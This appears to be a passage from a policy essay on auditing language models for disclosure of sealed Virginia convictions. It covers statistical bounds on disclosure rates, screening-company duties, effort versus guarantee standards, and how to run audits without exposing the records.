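For non-disclosure, the most direct evidence is to ask the model many questions and count the disclosures. Suppose an auditor asks 3,000 independent questions and the conviction never comes up. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be

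(1 − p)^3000.

If an auditor asks a model 3,000 questions and finds no disclosures, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disclosure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of finding none would be about 5 per cent. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million questions without a disclosure. A single disclosure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

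The limit applies only to the kinds of question the auditor asked. If all 3,000 gave only Reyes's name, it doesn't cover questions that also include her age, her town and half of the newspaper's line. To be 95 per cent confident about the limits for five kinds of question together, an auditor needs to ask about 4,600 of each. The questions also have to be independent, so asking the same one 3,000 times with greedy decoding counts as asking it once.

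The person or software marking the answers can also make mistakes. If software misses one disclosure in ten, the limit on the disclosure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900.

Spreading the questions over many people measures the average disclosure rate rather than the rate for any one person. If the auditor picks 3,000 of Virginia's roughly 112,000 automatically sealed convictions at random, asks one question about each and finds no disclosure, the average rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The model could still reveal about 100 people's convictions every time someone asks about them, and Reyes could be one of those people.

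### What the law asks a company to prove

Under the Code of Virginia, a screening company must delete a record once it knows the record is sealed. Companies must acknowledge every sealing notice, so the State Police can show what each one knew and when. Companies must also "implement and follow reasonable procedures" to avoid keeping or selling inaccurate or incomplete records. Because this standard concerns a company's conduct, a single wrong record doesn't necessarily breach it. Failing to delete a record the company knows is sealed is a separate violation.

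Reyes also has a right to obtain the record that a screening company holds on her and anything else about her that it may sell. A company with a database can print her entry, but for a model the nearest equivalent would be the results of a search of the training files and a sample of the model's answers about her. The code doesn't specify whether a company would have to provide either.

A company has 30 days to answer a dispute, which is enough time to search files and run thousands of test questions but not to retrain a large model. The company may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, for example because the person who filed it has supplied too little information, as long as it explains why. It could easily drop a dispute if her letter says only that the model might have memorised her conviction. She would do better to enclose a saved chat in which the model stated the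 conviction, since the model may answer differently next time. The chat would also be her best evidence in a lawsuit for damages. She would not have to show what is in the weights for either the dispute or the lawsuit.

### Reasonable effort or a mathematical guarantee

The first argument for judging developers by reasonable effort is that nobody can yet prove how a large language model was trained, so a rule demanding proof would in effect ban such models or go unenforced. The law also doesn't expect perfection from people. Virginia, for example, protects court clerks who disclose a record by accident. Finally, a mathematical guarantee covers only the documents someone has found.

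Regulators can enforce a standard of effort without being certain of catching every violation. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who inspects developers repeatedly and penalises those who fail, though each inspection may miss a violation. If one inspection catches a cheating developer 10 per cent of the time, 20 independent inspections will catch it 88 per cent of the time. But inspections that use the same test on the same model aren't independent, and all 20 may miss the same violation.

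The argument for requiring a guarantee is that outsiders can't easily judge effort. Courts often judge it by industry norms, and the standard tests of unlearning have repeatedly been too weak. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls current audits "superficial" and warns of models that appear to forget data but retain it. A model can also repeat a mistake to everyone who asks, whereas a clerk's mistake usually reaches one person.

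Reasonable effort seems the right test for a duty not to disclose, provided that it includes a measured result. The developer could report the kinds of question it tested, how many of each it asked, and the highest disclosure rate consistent with the answers. A court cannot check a bare statement that the developer "took appropriate measures". If the law bans keeping the record, the developer should have to show which files it trained on, because a low disclosure rate is the wrong kind of evidence. A developer that claims to meet a particular ε should have to provide both a proof for the training method and evidence that it used that method.

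### Auditing without exposing the record

An auditor who tests a model for sealed convictions needs a list of them, and each test question may pass part of that list to the developer. "Was Dana Reyes convicted of petit larceny?" would reveal the conviction to anyone who read the chat logs. The method of Liang and colleagues hides the model's weights from the auditor, but it has the same problem because the developer receives the auditor's text in full.

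The safest arrangement is for the auditor to run a copy of the model on its own computers. If the developer refuses, the auditor can ask open questions, such as whether Reyes has a criminal record, and privately check the answers against the sealed list. It can also ask the same questions about 99 similar people with no record, so that her name in the log reveals little. This protects her less against a screening company, which may have her old record on file and could work out why the auditor asked about her.

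Screening companies must also delete sealing notices after acting on them, so a company that released a new model a year later would no longer have Reyes's notice to test it with. The State Police keep the sealed records and may use them to help screening companies comply, so the police are better placed to run later tests.

The auditor should publish only totals, because a list of the people whose convictions the model disclosed would also disclose those convictions. Reyes should be able to get her own result. If the model revealed her conviction, she would also need the transcript for a lawsuit, so the auditor would have to keep it under seal until the time limit for suing had passed.
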